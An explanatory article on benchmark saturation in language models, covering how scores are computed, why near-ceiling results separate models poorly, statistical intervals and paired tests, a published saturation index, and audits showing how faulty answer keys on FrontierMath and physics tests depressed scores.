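# Benchmark saturation in language models: what near-perfect scores, self-grading and open-ended tests can show about capability

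## What is a saturated benchmark, and which tests are saturated now?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Most of the well-known benchmarks for language models (the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text and write replies to users) resemble school or university exams. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and customers, journalists and governments treat them as a measure of progress. Benchmark results have also influenced support for AI research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a poor showing on a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark contributed to a loss of interest and funding, and how a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, revived both in 2012.

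A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum, which makes it much less useful for comparing them. By late 2026, most of the famous exam-style tests in mathematics and science are saturated.

### How a benchmark produces a score

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. A benchmark also has an answer key, which stores the answers, and a scoring rule, which sets how a response earns points. An easy physics item might read: "A stone falls from rest from a height of 20 metres. Taking gravity as 10 metres per second squared and ignoring the air, how long does it fall? (A) 1 second, (B) 2 seconds, (C) 4 seconds, (D) 20 seconds."

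The key for this item is B. The model receives the question with an instruction to end with a letter. It calculates the time as the square root of twice the height divided by gravity, which is the square root of 4, or two seconds, and ends its response with "Answer: B". A short program compares the letter with the key and awards one point if they match. A model that reasons correctly but writes C gets no point, and neither does one that ends with "two seconds" and no letter, if the program looks only for letters. A lucky guess at B gets the full point. Accuracy is the number of points divided by the number of items, so 150 right answers out of 200 make 75%. With four options, blind guessing scores about 25%.

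Other benchmarks require more than choosing a letter. In FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, the model must submit a small Python function that returns the answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a correct answer scores 1 point, and a wrong or missing one scores 0. When answers are free text, a second language model can judge whether they match the key. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does this for one of its exams, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

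The way testers handle refusals can change a score substantially. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions because of its safeguards. When the testing company Vals AI had an older Claude model answer those questions instead, the score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam, was 93.18%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score fell to 55.56% when every refusal was counted as a wrong answer.

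The ceiling of a benchmark is the highest score it allows in practice, and it may be below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for 6 items in a 200-item test, a test-taker who answers every item correctly will score 97%. Anyone who sees a model score 96% on that test would need to know about the errors in the key to tell how much room is left for improvement.

### Saturation, stagnation and human level

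*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are near the ceiling and too close together to distinguish statistically. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study were saturated. The paper uses "stagnation" for cases where the top scores are too close to distinguish but not near the ceiling, such as when they are all around 40%. The cause may be a weakness the models all share or a test too noisy to detect real differences.

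The distinction matters because stagnation can end. A new kind of model may score well above the rest, and the same test then separates models again. That cannot happen at the ceiling, where there is no room to score higher. In practice, stagnation is hard to tell apart from a ceiling because few benchmarks come with a good estimate of their ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in.

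A benchmark can still separate models after they reach human level. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The score-tracking site CodeSOTA gives a human baseline of about 65% for specialists in their own field and 34% for experts from other fields. A model that scores 70% has therefore passed the specialists, but the test can still distinguish it from a better model that scores 80% or 90%. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, says in its podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that GPQA dates from the end of 2023 and did not saturate until about two years later. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, immediately saturated some supposedly hard mathematics tests when they arrived, but not GPQA.

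Whether saturation is good or bad depends on the test's purpose. If the items measure the intended skill, a score at the ceiling means that models have mastered it, and Akhtar and colleagues accept that the task can then be called "solved". Burnham argues that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is useful, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a known fact.

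A saturated benchmark can no longer measure further improvement in models. A very high score may also overstate a model's ability. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* attributes saturation partly to better models and partly to the likely presence of many test sets in their training data, which is known as contamination. A model that has seen the answers can reach the top score without having the skill being tested.

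Even a clean score covers only the kind of task in the test. A model that aces GPQA Diamond, often described as PhD-level science, may still be unable to do a PhD student's work. Burnham replies that such a model can very probably answer other GPQA-type questions. That seems right, but it is a narrower claim than "PhD-level science" suggests.

### The succession of mathematics and exam tests

The best-known tests range widely in difficulty. GSM8K consists of word problems for schoolchildren. MATH takes its problems from secondary-school competitions, and AIME is an American competition with two fifteen-problem papers a year. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, from law to medicine. GPQA Diamond is harder than MMLU, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has about 2,500 specialist questions from across the academic disciplines, is harder still. FrontierMath runs from undergraduate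 problems up to Tier 4, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes as research-level mathematics.

The tests' makers or the models' developers published the early scores in the table, except for GPT-5 Pro's Tier 4 score, which comes from Epoch AI's own run, reported in its *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The latest scores for the three hardest tests come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 release page for the model. Those for MMLU and MATH come from Agarwal and Jain (2026), *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*.

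| Test | Year of release | Early score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 44% (GPT-3) | 90.6% (Sarvam-105B) |
| MATH | 2021 | 7% (GPT-2) | 98.6% (Sarvam-105B, 500-problem subset) |
| GSM8K | 2021 | 55% (GPT-3 with a separate answer-checker) | absent from OpenAI's 2026 table |
| AIME | yearly | 12% (GPT-4o, 2024 papers) | 100% (GPT-5.2, 2025 papers); absent from OpenAI's 2026 table |
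| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 39% (GPT-4) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | below 10% (o1) | 65.0% with tools (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 2025 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro, original version) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, corrected version) |

Agarwal and Jain surveyed four leading model families in August 2026 and found that their developers no longer report scores on two older tests, MMLU and MATH-500 (the usual 500-problem subset of MATH). The current scores in those rows therefore belong to Sarvam-105B, a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI that is some way behind the leaders. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) does mention a GSM8K problem that even GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets wrong, but it is close to a trick question and people miss it too.

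GPQA Diamond is the clearest current case of saturation. The six models in OpenAI's comparison score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of about seven questions out of 198. Artificial Analysis has dropped the test from its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. The September version still included it, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* shows, but the version in use by November does not.

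FrontierMath Tier 4 is a less simple case. OpenAI calls it saturated, and 97.6% fits 40 right answers out of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. But the other models in the same table score 87.8%, 87.8%, 83.0% and 73.2%, so the test still separated a strong model from a weaker one in September. It has almost nothing left to register about whatever comes after GPT-6 Astra. (The climb from 13% also looks steeper than it was, because Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems in June 2026 and scores rose as a result.)

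Humanity's Last Exam is the only test in the table on which the top models still have clear room to improve. With tools, three Claude models score between 63.6% and 65.0%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2%. The closeness of the Claude scores resembles stagnation, but three models from one company are thin evidence for it. Differences this small are also unreliable, since Agarwal and Jain list Claude Opus 5 at 64.7% and OpenAI lists it at 63.6%, a discrepancy nearly as large as the gap between the three models. Artificial Analysis now uses a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond, on which Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first and GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

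### What a ceiling score leaves open

A bathroom scale that stops at 120 kilograms gives the same reading for someone who weighs 125 kilograms and someone who weighs 180. A reading of 120 shows only that the person weighs at least that much. Similarly, a score at a benchmark's ceiling shows that a model can do at least what the test requires, but not how much more it can do.

Sarvam-105B scores 98.6% on MATH-500, so another model can beat it by at most 1.4 points. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Agarwal and Jain list the same model at 11.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 64.7%. A reader who had only the MATH-500 score could not guess that gap, though the two tests cover different subjects.

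The lower bound also holds only if the model earned its score through the skill under test. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because the flaws were historical, they might have been in the models' training data, so OpenAI built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on that version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

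The perfect score therefore overstated how reliably the model could attack new targets, whether because of contamination or because the new flaws were harder. It also compressed the gap between the two models to a ratio of about 1.3, compared with seven on the new version. During the newer test, GPT-6 Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, an ability that a test of known flaws is not designed to measure.

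A lower bound on ability is enough for some purposes. A school that wants a program to mark arithmetic homework only needs to know that the program can do arithmetic. Developers need more because they have to see whether a change in training made a model better. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.9%, with two settings changed from the usual test set-up, so the next model can improve on that score by at most 0.1 percentage points.

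Saturation also makes it hard for buyers to tell whether a cheaper model is as capable as an expensive one. In November, Artificial Analysis rated GPT-6.2 Sol level with GPT-6 Astra on its index, at about 15% of the cost per task. That comparison is informative because a better model could still score higher on the index. On a saturated exam, any cheap model that reaches the ceiling looks as good as the most expensive one, and buyers find out only after choosing it whether it can handle harder work as well.

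Safety evaluators have the greatest need for harder tests, because they may have to show that a model has not crossed a danger threshold, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems. They usually argue that if a model cannot do a task that is easier than the dangerous one, it presumably cannot do the dangerous one either. If the model passes the easier task, that does not prove it is dangerous, but the test can no longer support the claim that it is safe, and evaluators have to find a harder task that the model still fails.

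Failing a test may be weak evidence that a task will stay beyond a model. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that tests before release do not set an upper limit on what a model can do if it can improve at a task through repeated attempts after release. Models have so far shown little or no such learning in Epoch AI's own test, which has them play a long board game repeatedly.

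Some benchmarks are not yet saturated. OpenAI's release page lists GPT-6 Astra at 41.4% on AutomationBench, which consists of office workflows across several business applications, and at 42.4% on ExploitGym, a second test of software attacks. According to Epoch AI, models have largely saturated benchmarks made up of text-only tasks that have easily graded answers and that human experts can solve in several hours. Nearly every test in the table is of this kind.

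Three questions follow. How much can we still learn from high scores by examining the remaining errors, or the test itself, more closely? Could a model's grading of its own answers replace a harder exam that nobody has written yet? And does creative or open-ended work, which has no answer key, need a different kind of test?

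## Why do two near-perfect scores say so little about which model is better?

If GPQA Diamond had used 198 different questions of the same kind, each of the six models in OpenAI's comparison would have scored slightly higher or lower by chance. A ranking is informative only if the gaps between the scores are larger than this chance variation. As scores approach 100%, the gaps shrink faster than the variation does.

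### How far chance moves a score

The standard error of a score is the typical size of its chance variation. To derive it, suppose a model answers each item correctly with probability s, independently of the other items, and earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average score on a single item is s. The model scores 1 − s above this average with probability s, and s below it with probability 1 − s. The variance is the average squared distance from the average, so it equals s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s² = s(1 − s).

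Variances of independent items add up, so the total over n items has a variance of n × s(1 − s). The score is the total divided by n. That divides the variance by n² and leaves s(1 − s)/n, and taking the square root returns it to the units of the score:

standard error of a score = √( s(1 − s) / n )

For the difference between two models' scores, s₁ and s₂, the variances add once more:

standard error of a difference = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₂(1 − s₂)/n )

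By convention, a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors is statistically significant, because two equally good models would produce a gap that large in only 5% of comparisons.

On GPQA Diamond, the scores of the six models in OpenAI's comparison ranged from 92.6% to 96.0%. If each score comes from a single run, the standard error of the difference between the highest and lowest scores is about 2.3 points, so the 3.4-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors. Even this overstates the evidence for the ranking, because it compares the best of six models with the worst. Six equally good models, each tested on a separate set of questions of this size, would typically end up about 1.8 of these standard errors apart from top to bottom.

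These statistical methods are not new, but developers of language models mostly published scores without them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, described a "highest number is best" mentality in the field and gave its researchers the formulas. Miller treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible items, and the score as evidence of the model's underlying skill across that population.

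That assumption suits GPQA Diamond, because the exam's makers already have the answers to its 198 questions and nobody needs a model to supply them. If those particular questions were all that mattered, a model with 190 right answers would be better than a model with 183, whatever the error bars. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts this reasoning for cases where the particular questions are what matters, such as a driving test with a published question list or a famous unsolved problem.

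### The same improvement at 60% and at 98%

The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers for every wrong one. Raising a score from 60% to 75% doubles the odds, from 1.5 to 3, and raising it from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them, from 49 to 99. A test of 1,000 items detects the first improvement easily but the second poorly.

| | 60% against 75% | 98% against 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 15 points | 1 point |
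| Standard error of the gap, 1,000 items per model | 2.1 points | 0.54 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| Items needed for 80% power | about 150 | about 2,300 |

Power, in the last row, is the chance that a test will find a real gap statistically significant. For 80% power the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold, plus 0.84 so that bad luck pulls the result back below it only one time in five. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

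n = 2.8² × ( s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂) ) / gap²

By the same formula, halving the error rate is harder to detect the closer a model is to a perfect score. The resulting difference in scores is proportional to the original error rate, while the standard error is proportional only to its square root and so shrinks more slowly. Detecting an improvement from 99% to 99.5% would take about 4,700 items, twice as many as from 98% to 99%.

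When two models score near 100%, the evidence for which is better depends on how many mistakes they make, so a long test with few mistakes can provide as little evidence as a short one. On a test with 2,300 items, a model scoring 98% makes about 46 mistakes and one scoring 99% makes about 23. On a test with 4,700 items, models scoring 99% and 99.5% make about 47 and 23, so the longer test gives us about the same number of mistakes to compare.

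Miller's planning example requires 969 items to detect a 3-point gap, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. That is sensible when models score near the middle of a test's range. But a model at 98% cannot gain 3 points, and 1,000 items are too few to reliably detect a halving of its error rate.

The odds matter to anyone who uses a model on a large scale. If a company gives a model 1,000 routine tasks a day, moving from 98% to 99% cuts daily failures from 20 to 10, even though the score rises by only one percentage point. Some researchers therefore compare gains by the logarithm of the odds. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification dataset, does so because models score about twenty points higher on one of its two test sets, which leaves less room for gains there.

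Changing the scale does not add information, however. On 1,000 items, the 95% interval for the ratio of the odds runs from about 1.7 to 2.4 in the comparison of 60% with 75%. For 98% against 99% it runs from about 0.9 to 4.3. The second model's odds could be four times as good as the first's, or slightly worse. (Whether odds or percentages measure an amount of capability at all is a separate dispute.)

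### Perfect scores on short tests

A year's AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model that gets 29 right scores 96.7%, with a standard error that is also 3.3 points. If all the problems were equally hard, a model with a true success rate of 95% would get a perfect score about once in five attempts, and a model with a true rate of 98% would get one slightly more than half the time. Scores of 100% and 96.7% therefore provide very little information about the difference between two models.

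The formula for the standard error also becomes unreliable for near-perfect scores. At a score of 100%, s(1 − s) is zero, so the standard error is zero, as if the model were certain to be perfect. At 29 out of 30, the usual 95% interval (the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from 90.2% to 103.1%. On a 30-item test, the interval extends above 100% for scores of 27, 28 and 29.

The cause is the normal approximation, which treats chance variation as a symmetrical bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies this for large samples. But a score near 100% can fall much further than it can rise, so its distribution is lopsided, and the curve fits reasonably well only when the test has many items.

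Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to measure how often each kind of interval contains the true accuracy. They drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 100% and generated 80,000 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items. With 100 items, the standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

That figure averages over all accuracies, and coverage is worse for accuracies near 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 98% answers all 100 items correctly about 13% of the time. When it does, the interval has zero width and excludes 98%, so its coverage is at most 87%.

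Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The standard method computes the standard error at the observed score. The Wilson interval instead contains every true accuracy from which the observed score is at most 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error computed at that true accuracy. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

( s + z²/2n ± z√( s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

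For a perfect score the lower end simplifies to n/(n + 3.84), which is easy to work out by hand.

The other replacement is Bayesian. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the results. The outcome is a Beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions, with one parameter equal to the number of right answers plus one and the other to the number of wrong answers plus one. The middle 95% of that curve is the interval. On a 30-item test the two methods nearly agree:

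| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% | 88.8% to 99.9% |
| 29 of 30 | 90.2% to 103.1% | 83.3% to 99.4% | 83.3% to 99.2% |

The intervals for 30 and 29 right answers overlap almost entirely.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking correctly answered all 77 items of an official American law-school admission test. Most other frontier models in the study scored between 92% and 99%. For a perfect score on 77 items, the lower bound of the 95% Wilson interval is 95.2%, well inside that range.

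Failing to find a significant difference between two accuracies does not establish that they are equal. Showing that they lie within 2 points of each other takes a separate test. The LSAT study ran that test only on a larger set of 1,037 items, because 77 were too few. When two models share the top of a saturated benchmark, usually no test has shown either that their accuracies differ or that they are equivalent.

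### Comparing models item by item

The calculations so far use only each model's total score. When two models answer the same items, we can compare them more precisely by looking at their results item by item. Items that both models get right or both get wrong don't show which model is better, so McNemar's test, from 1947, counts only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models were equally good, each would be right on about half of those items, as in a series of coin tosses.

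Suppose the models at 98% and 99% took the same 1,000-item test, so the first made 20 mistakes and the second made 10. The strength of the evidence that the second is better depends on how many of those mistakes they share.

| Mistakes in common | Items only the better model got right | Items only the weaker model got right | Gap in standard errors | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
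| 0 | 20 | 10 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 2.2 | 4% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.2% |

The totals are identical in all three rows, yet the evidence ranges from weak to strong. The standard error of the gap is now roughly √(d/n), where d is the share of the n items on which the models disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) multiplies this by 2.8 to find the smallest gap that a comparison can detect with 80% power. On its test of 200 questions about videos, two methods disagreed on 35, so the smallest detectable gap was 8.3 points. In the example above, the smallest detectable gap falls from 1.5 points when the models share no mistakes to 0.9 when they share ten.

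Real models usually fall somewhere in the middle. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference on many benchmarks is about the same as that of a single score. For a model at 98% on 1,000 items, that is 0.44 points, so a 1-point gap is about 2.3 standard errors, close to the middle row. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar result for 40 pairs on a public leaderboard. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired test. At that ratio, telling 98% from 99% would take about 1,100 items instead of 2,300.

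Pairing also removes most of the effect of wrong answer keys, since both models usually lose the same point when a key is wrong. Repeated runs reduce the noise from variation in one model's answers to the same question.

A model still needs a lead of at least six items, on a test of any length, to be significantly ahead at the 5% level. If two models disagree on five items and one of them wins all five, the probability of so lopsided a result by chance is 6%. With six items, it is 3%. A six-item lead is 0.6 percentage points on a 1,000-item test but 20 points on the 30 problems of AIME, so a model with a perfect AIME score is significantly ahead only of models that got 24 or fewer right.

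The same reasoning applies to FrontierMath Tier 4, where GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 40 right answers out of 41 and its two nearest rivals' scores correspond to 36 each. Since GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, the problems that only it or a given rival solved must have split 4 to 0 or 5 to 1 in its favor. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 4 to 0 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 5 to 1 22% of the time. Against the model at 73.2%, or 30 right answers, the split is 10 to 0 or 11 to 1, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time. September's results on this test therefore separate GPT-6 Astra from the weakest model in the table, but they do not establish that it is better than the two in second place.

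Total scores usually do not show exactly how many questions each model got right that the other got wrong, so a paired test needs the results for each question. A release page that lists only percentages does not include them.

A large number of questions does not guarantee a clear ranking either. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has 12,032 questions. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten of its leaderboard and found that four of the nine gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect with 80% power. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 items, two older models were 0.46 points apart. That gap was significant under one standard version of McNemar's test but not under another.

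A test can also hold less information than its number of items suggests. All the formulas above require the items to be independent, but many benchmarks include several questions about one passage or many versions generated from one problem. A model that misreads a passage tends to miss all the questions about it. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension test.

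*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how drawing problems from fewer sources affects the variation in scores on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school word problem, generated from a template. When a small mathematics model answered 100 problems from 100 templates, its score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The standard correction for grouped items treats those 100 problems as equivalent to about 13 independent ones. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software projects. There, 40 tasks from two projects were equivalent to about 26 tasks drawn at random.

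### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Akhtar and colleagues based their estimate that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated on 60 text-only benchmarks. They collected candidates from 61 reports by major developers and from highly cited papers, kept those with clear scoring rules and up-to-date leaderboards, and added some to cover missing kinds of test. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the first- and fifth-place models' scores by the standard error of that gap. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is this ratio. The index is 1 when the top five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out.

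For this calculation, Akhtar and colleagues modify the usual standard error by replacing the number of items with its square root, so a 1,000-item test counts as having about 32 items. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they wanted to keep the largest from dominating the results.

Their "nearly half" are the 29 benchmarks with an index of 0.7 or above, which they call high saturation; 14 of these reached 0.9. The index measures how close together the top scores are and has no separate term for how close they are to the ceiling, so the 29 can include benchmarks where scores have stalled below it. LiveBench, a regularly updated mix of tasks, has an index of 0.99 although its top score was only about 79%.

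The index depends heavily on the choice of exponent. Suppose the first and fifth models score 95% and 93% on 1,000 items. With the exponent of 0.5, the index is about 0.89, near the top of the scale, but with the full 1,000 items it is about 0.03. The table applies the same change to the paper's five worked examples. The last two columns are recalculated from the paper's figures.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | Published index | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Index with all items counted |
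|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 2.9 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | 4.2 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | 8.7 | below 0.01 |

Neither version is right in every case. With the paper's exponent, LiveCodeBench, a programming test, counts as highly saturated even though its first and fifth models are 2.9 ordinary standard errors apart. But counting every item makes MATH-500 look unsaturated, even though its top five models differ by five questions, too few for an ordinary statistical test to separate them.

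exp(−R²) falls very steeply as R grows. A gap of 1.96 standard errors, the usual limit of what chance can explain, brings the index down to 0.02. If five equally good models differed only by independent luck, the first and fifth would typically be about 1.6 standard errors apart. That gives an index of about 0.07, which counts as "low" saturation on the index's scale. The exponent of 0.5 offsets this steepness, but by far too much on long tests.

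It is legitimate to count grouped items as fewer than n. But Qiu's results show that the right reduction varies widely between benchmarks, and that cutting 1,000 items to 32 would be extreme for most of them.

Akhtar and colleagues tested how sensitive the index is to its settings. When they counted all the items instead of using the exponent of 0.5, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). But only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same one of the five saturation levels. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% stayed in the same level. They note that most of the moves were to a neighbouring level. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but the figure of "29 out of 60" depends heavily on the settings. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling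 in Language Models* (2026), by other researchers, applies the index with the original settings to seven writing benchmarks.

The study also found that the two most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and the size of its test set. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and those with larger test sets less so. The finding on size is partly a result of the method, because a larger test set shrinks the standard error, which lowers the index even if the scores stay the same.

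The finding about age is more informative because age does not enter the formula, but the raw trend is modest. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant on its own. The paper attributes it to developers continuing to optimise their models against familiar tests, which is plausible, but a single snapshot of leaderboards cannot confirm it.

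Several supposed safeguards made no clear difference to saturation. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets among the "myths" and say they have no protective effect. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support so firm a claim. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95% Wilson interval for the saturation rate of private tests would run from 15% to 85%.

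The comparison of answer formats covers more benchmarks, 31 that require free-form answers and 28 that offer fixed options. Their saturation rates did not differ meaningfully, but with groups of that size, a difference of up to about 25 percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

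Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. One example in the paper is ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles that had stayed unsaturated despite years of attention. GPT-6 Astra has since reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series.

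## How much of the last few per cent is error in the test itself?

A longer test reduces chance variation but not the effect of errors in the answer key. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a good model loses about 3% of the points however many items the test has. Once the best models score in the high nineties, these errors can account for most of the points they lose.

### How a wrong key lowers the ceiling

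Suppose a test has 1,000 items and 30 of its keys are wrong, which puts the ceiling at 97%. If e is the share of items with a wrong key, a model's score is given by

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

Here a is the model's accuracy on items whose answer key is correct, and m is the share of items with a wrong key on which the model's answer matches that key. A perfect model has a = 1 and m = 0. Someone guessing at random among four options has m = 0.25, and so scores higher than the perfect model on the 30 items with a wrong key.

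To score 98%, a model has to match at least ten wrong keys. On multiple-choice questions, a few matches could be luck. Otherwise, the model has probably memorised the keys or makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote them, perhaps because both learned from the same faulty textbook. A model that gets 99% of the correctly keyed items right and matches 20 of the 30 wrong keys also scores 98%, one point more than a model that answers every question correctly. Stanford (2025), reporting on its researchers' study of faulty test questions, warns that such flaws can promote weaker models and penalise better ones.

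Wrong keys account for a larger share of lost points as models improve. On this test, they cause 30 (7%) of the roughly 418 points lost by a model with a true accuracy of 60%, and 30 of the roughly 40 lost by a model with a true accuracy of 99%. Halving the rate of real mistakes from 2% to 1% lowers the number of lost points only from 49 to 40.

One kind of label error is a wrong answer in the key. Another is a question that leaves out a necessary assumption, so a correct answer may not match the key.

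### The FrontierMath audit

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but many of them were still faulty. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days, so checking the answer key independently requires a lot of expert time.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that errors were found in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One had a faulty grader, and five versions of OpenAI's models gained a point when Epoch AI re-marked their answers. The other was misstated, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it once it was corrected. Epoch AI also found a mistake in a public sample problem, on which several models had lost the point despite correctly answering the question as written.

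In May, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, it released a corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's changelog, the update corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. That makes 147 faulty problems out of 350, or 42%.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". All scores rose, and Claude Fable 5, then new, led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

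Nobody could have scored 88% honestly on the old Tier 4 if all 19 of its faulty problems rejected correct answers, because the ceiling would then have been 62%. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on that version, which looks like a model that fails most research-level problems. Measured against a ceiling of 62%, it would have solved about three-fifths of the sound ones. (This is a rough estimate, since a model may have earned the odd point on a faulty problem.)

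The ranking of the models hardly changed, as expected when models lose the same points. The errors therefore mattered little for identifying the best model, but they misled anyone who used the scores to judge how far AI was from research-level mathematics, because much of the apparent difficulty came from faults in the test.

### Audits of exam questions

Researchers have cleaned up tests by hand before. MMLU-Redux is a re-annotated set of MMLU questions, and in 2025 Vendrow and colleagues published "platinum" versions of existing tests, also to remove faulty items. As models approach the ceiling, such audits have produced more dramatic results.

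Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physics faculty and graduate researchers to review six physics tests, each in their own subfield. The reviewers first checked whether the question was well posed and the answer key correct. If so, they checked whether the grader had wrongly rejected a correct answer. They counted only the remaining failures as errors by the model. The table shows how they classified the failures and how correcting the tests changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score, averaged over several attempts per question.

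| Test | Failures examined | Faulty question or key | Faulty grading | Model wrong | GPT-5.6 Sol, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| CritPt | 26 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% → 87.5% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% → 87.2% |

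Of the 308 failures, the model was at fault in 19, or 6%.

Some of these gains are better evidence than others that the original test understated the model's ability. In HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the reviewers removed 86 of the 202 questions as faulty and repaired none. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the equivalent of about 96 points out of 202 before the audit and about 91 out of 116 afterwards, so its percentage score rose only because the test got shorter. That is legitimate if all 86 questions were faulty, but the size of the gain depends entirely on the reviewers' judgement. On CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed-matter theory, they repaired 29 questions and dropped only one. The model's score rose from about 31 right answers out of 50 to about 43 out of 49, with the same grading method before and after. This is stronger evidence, though a repair that spells out an assumption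 may also make a question a little easier.

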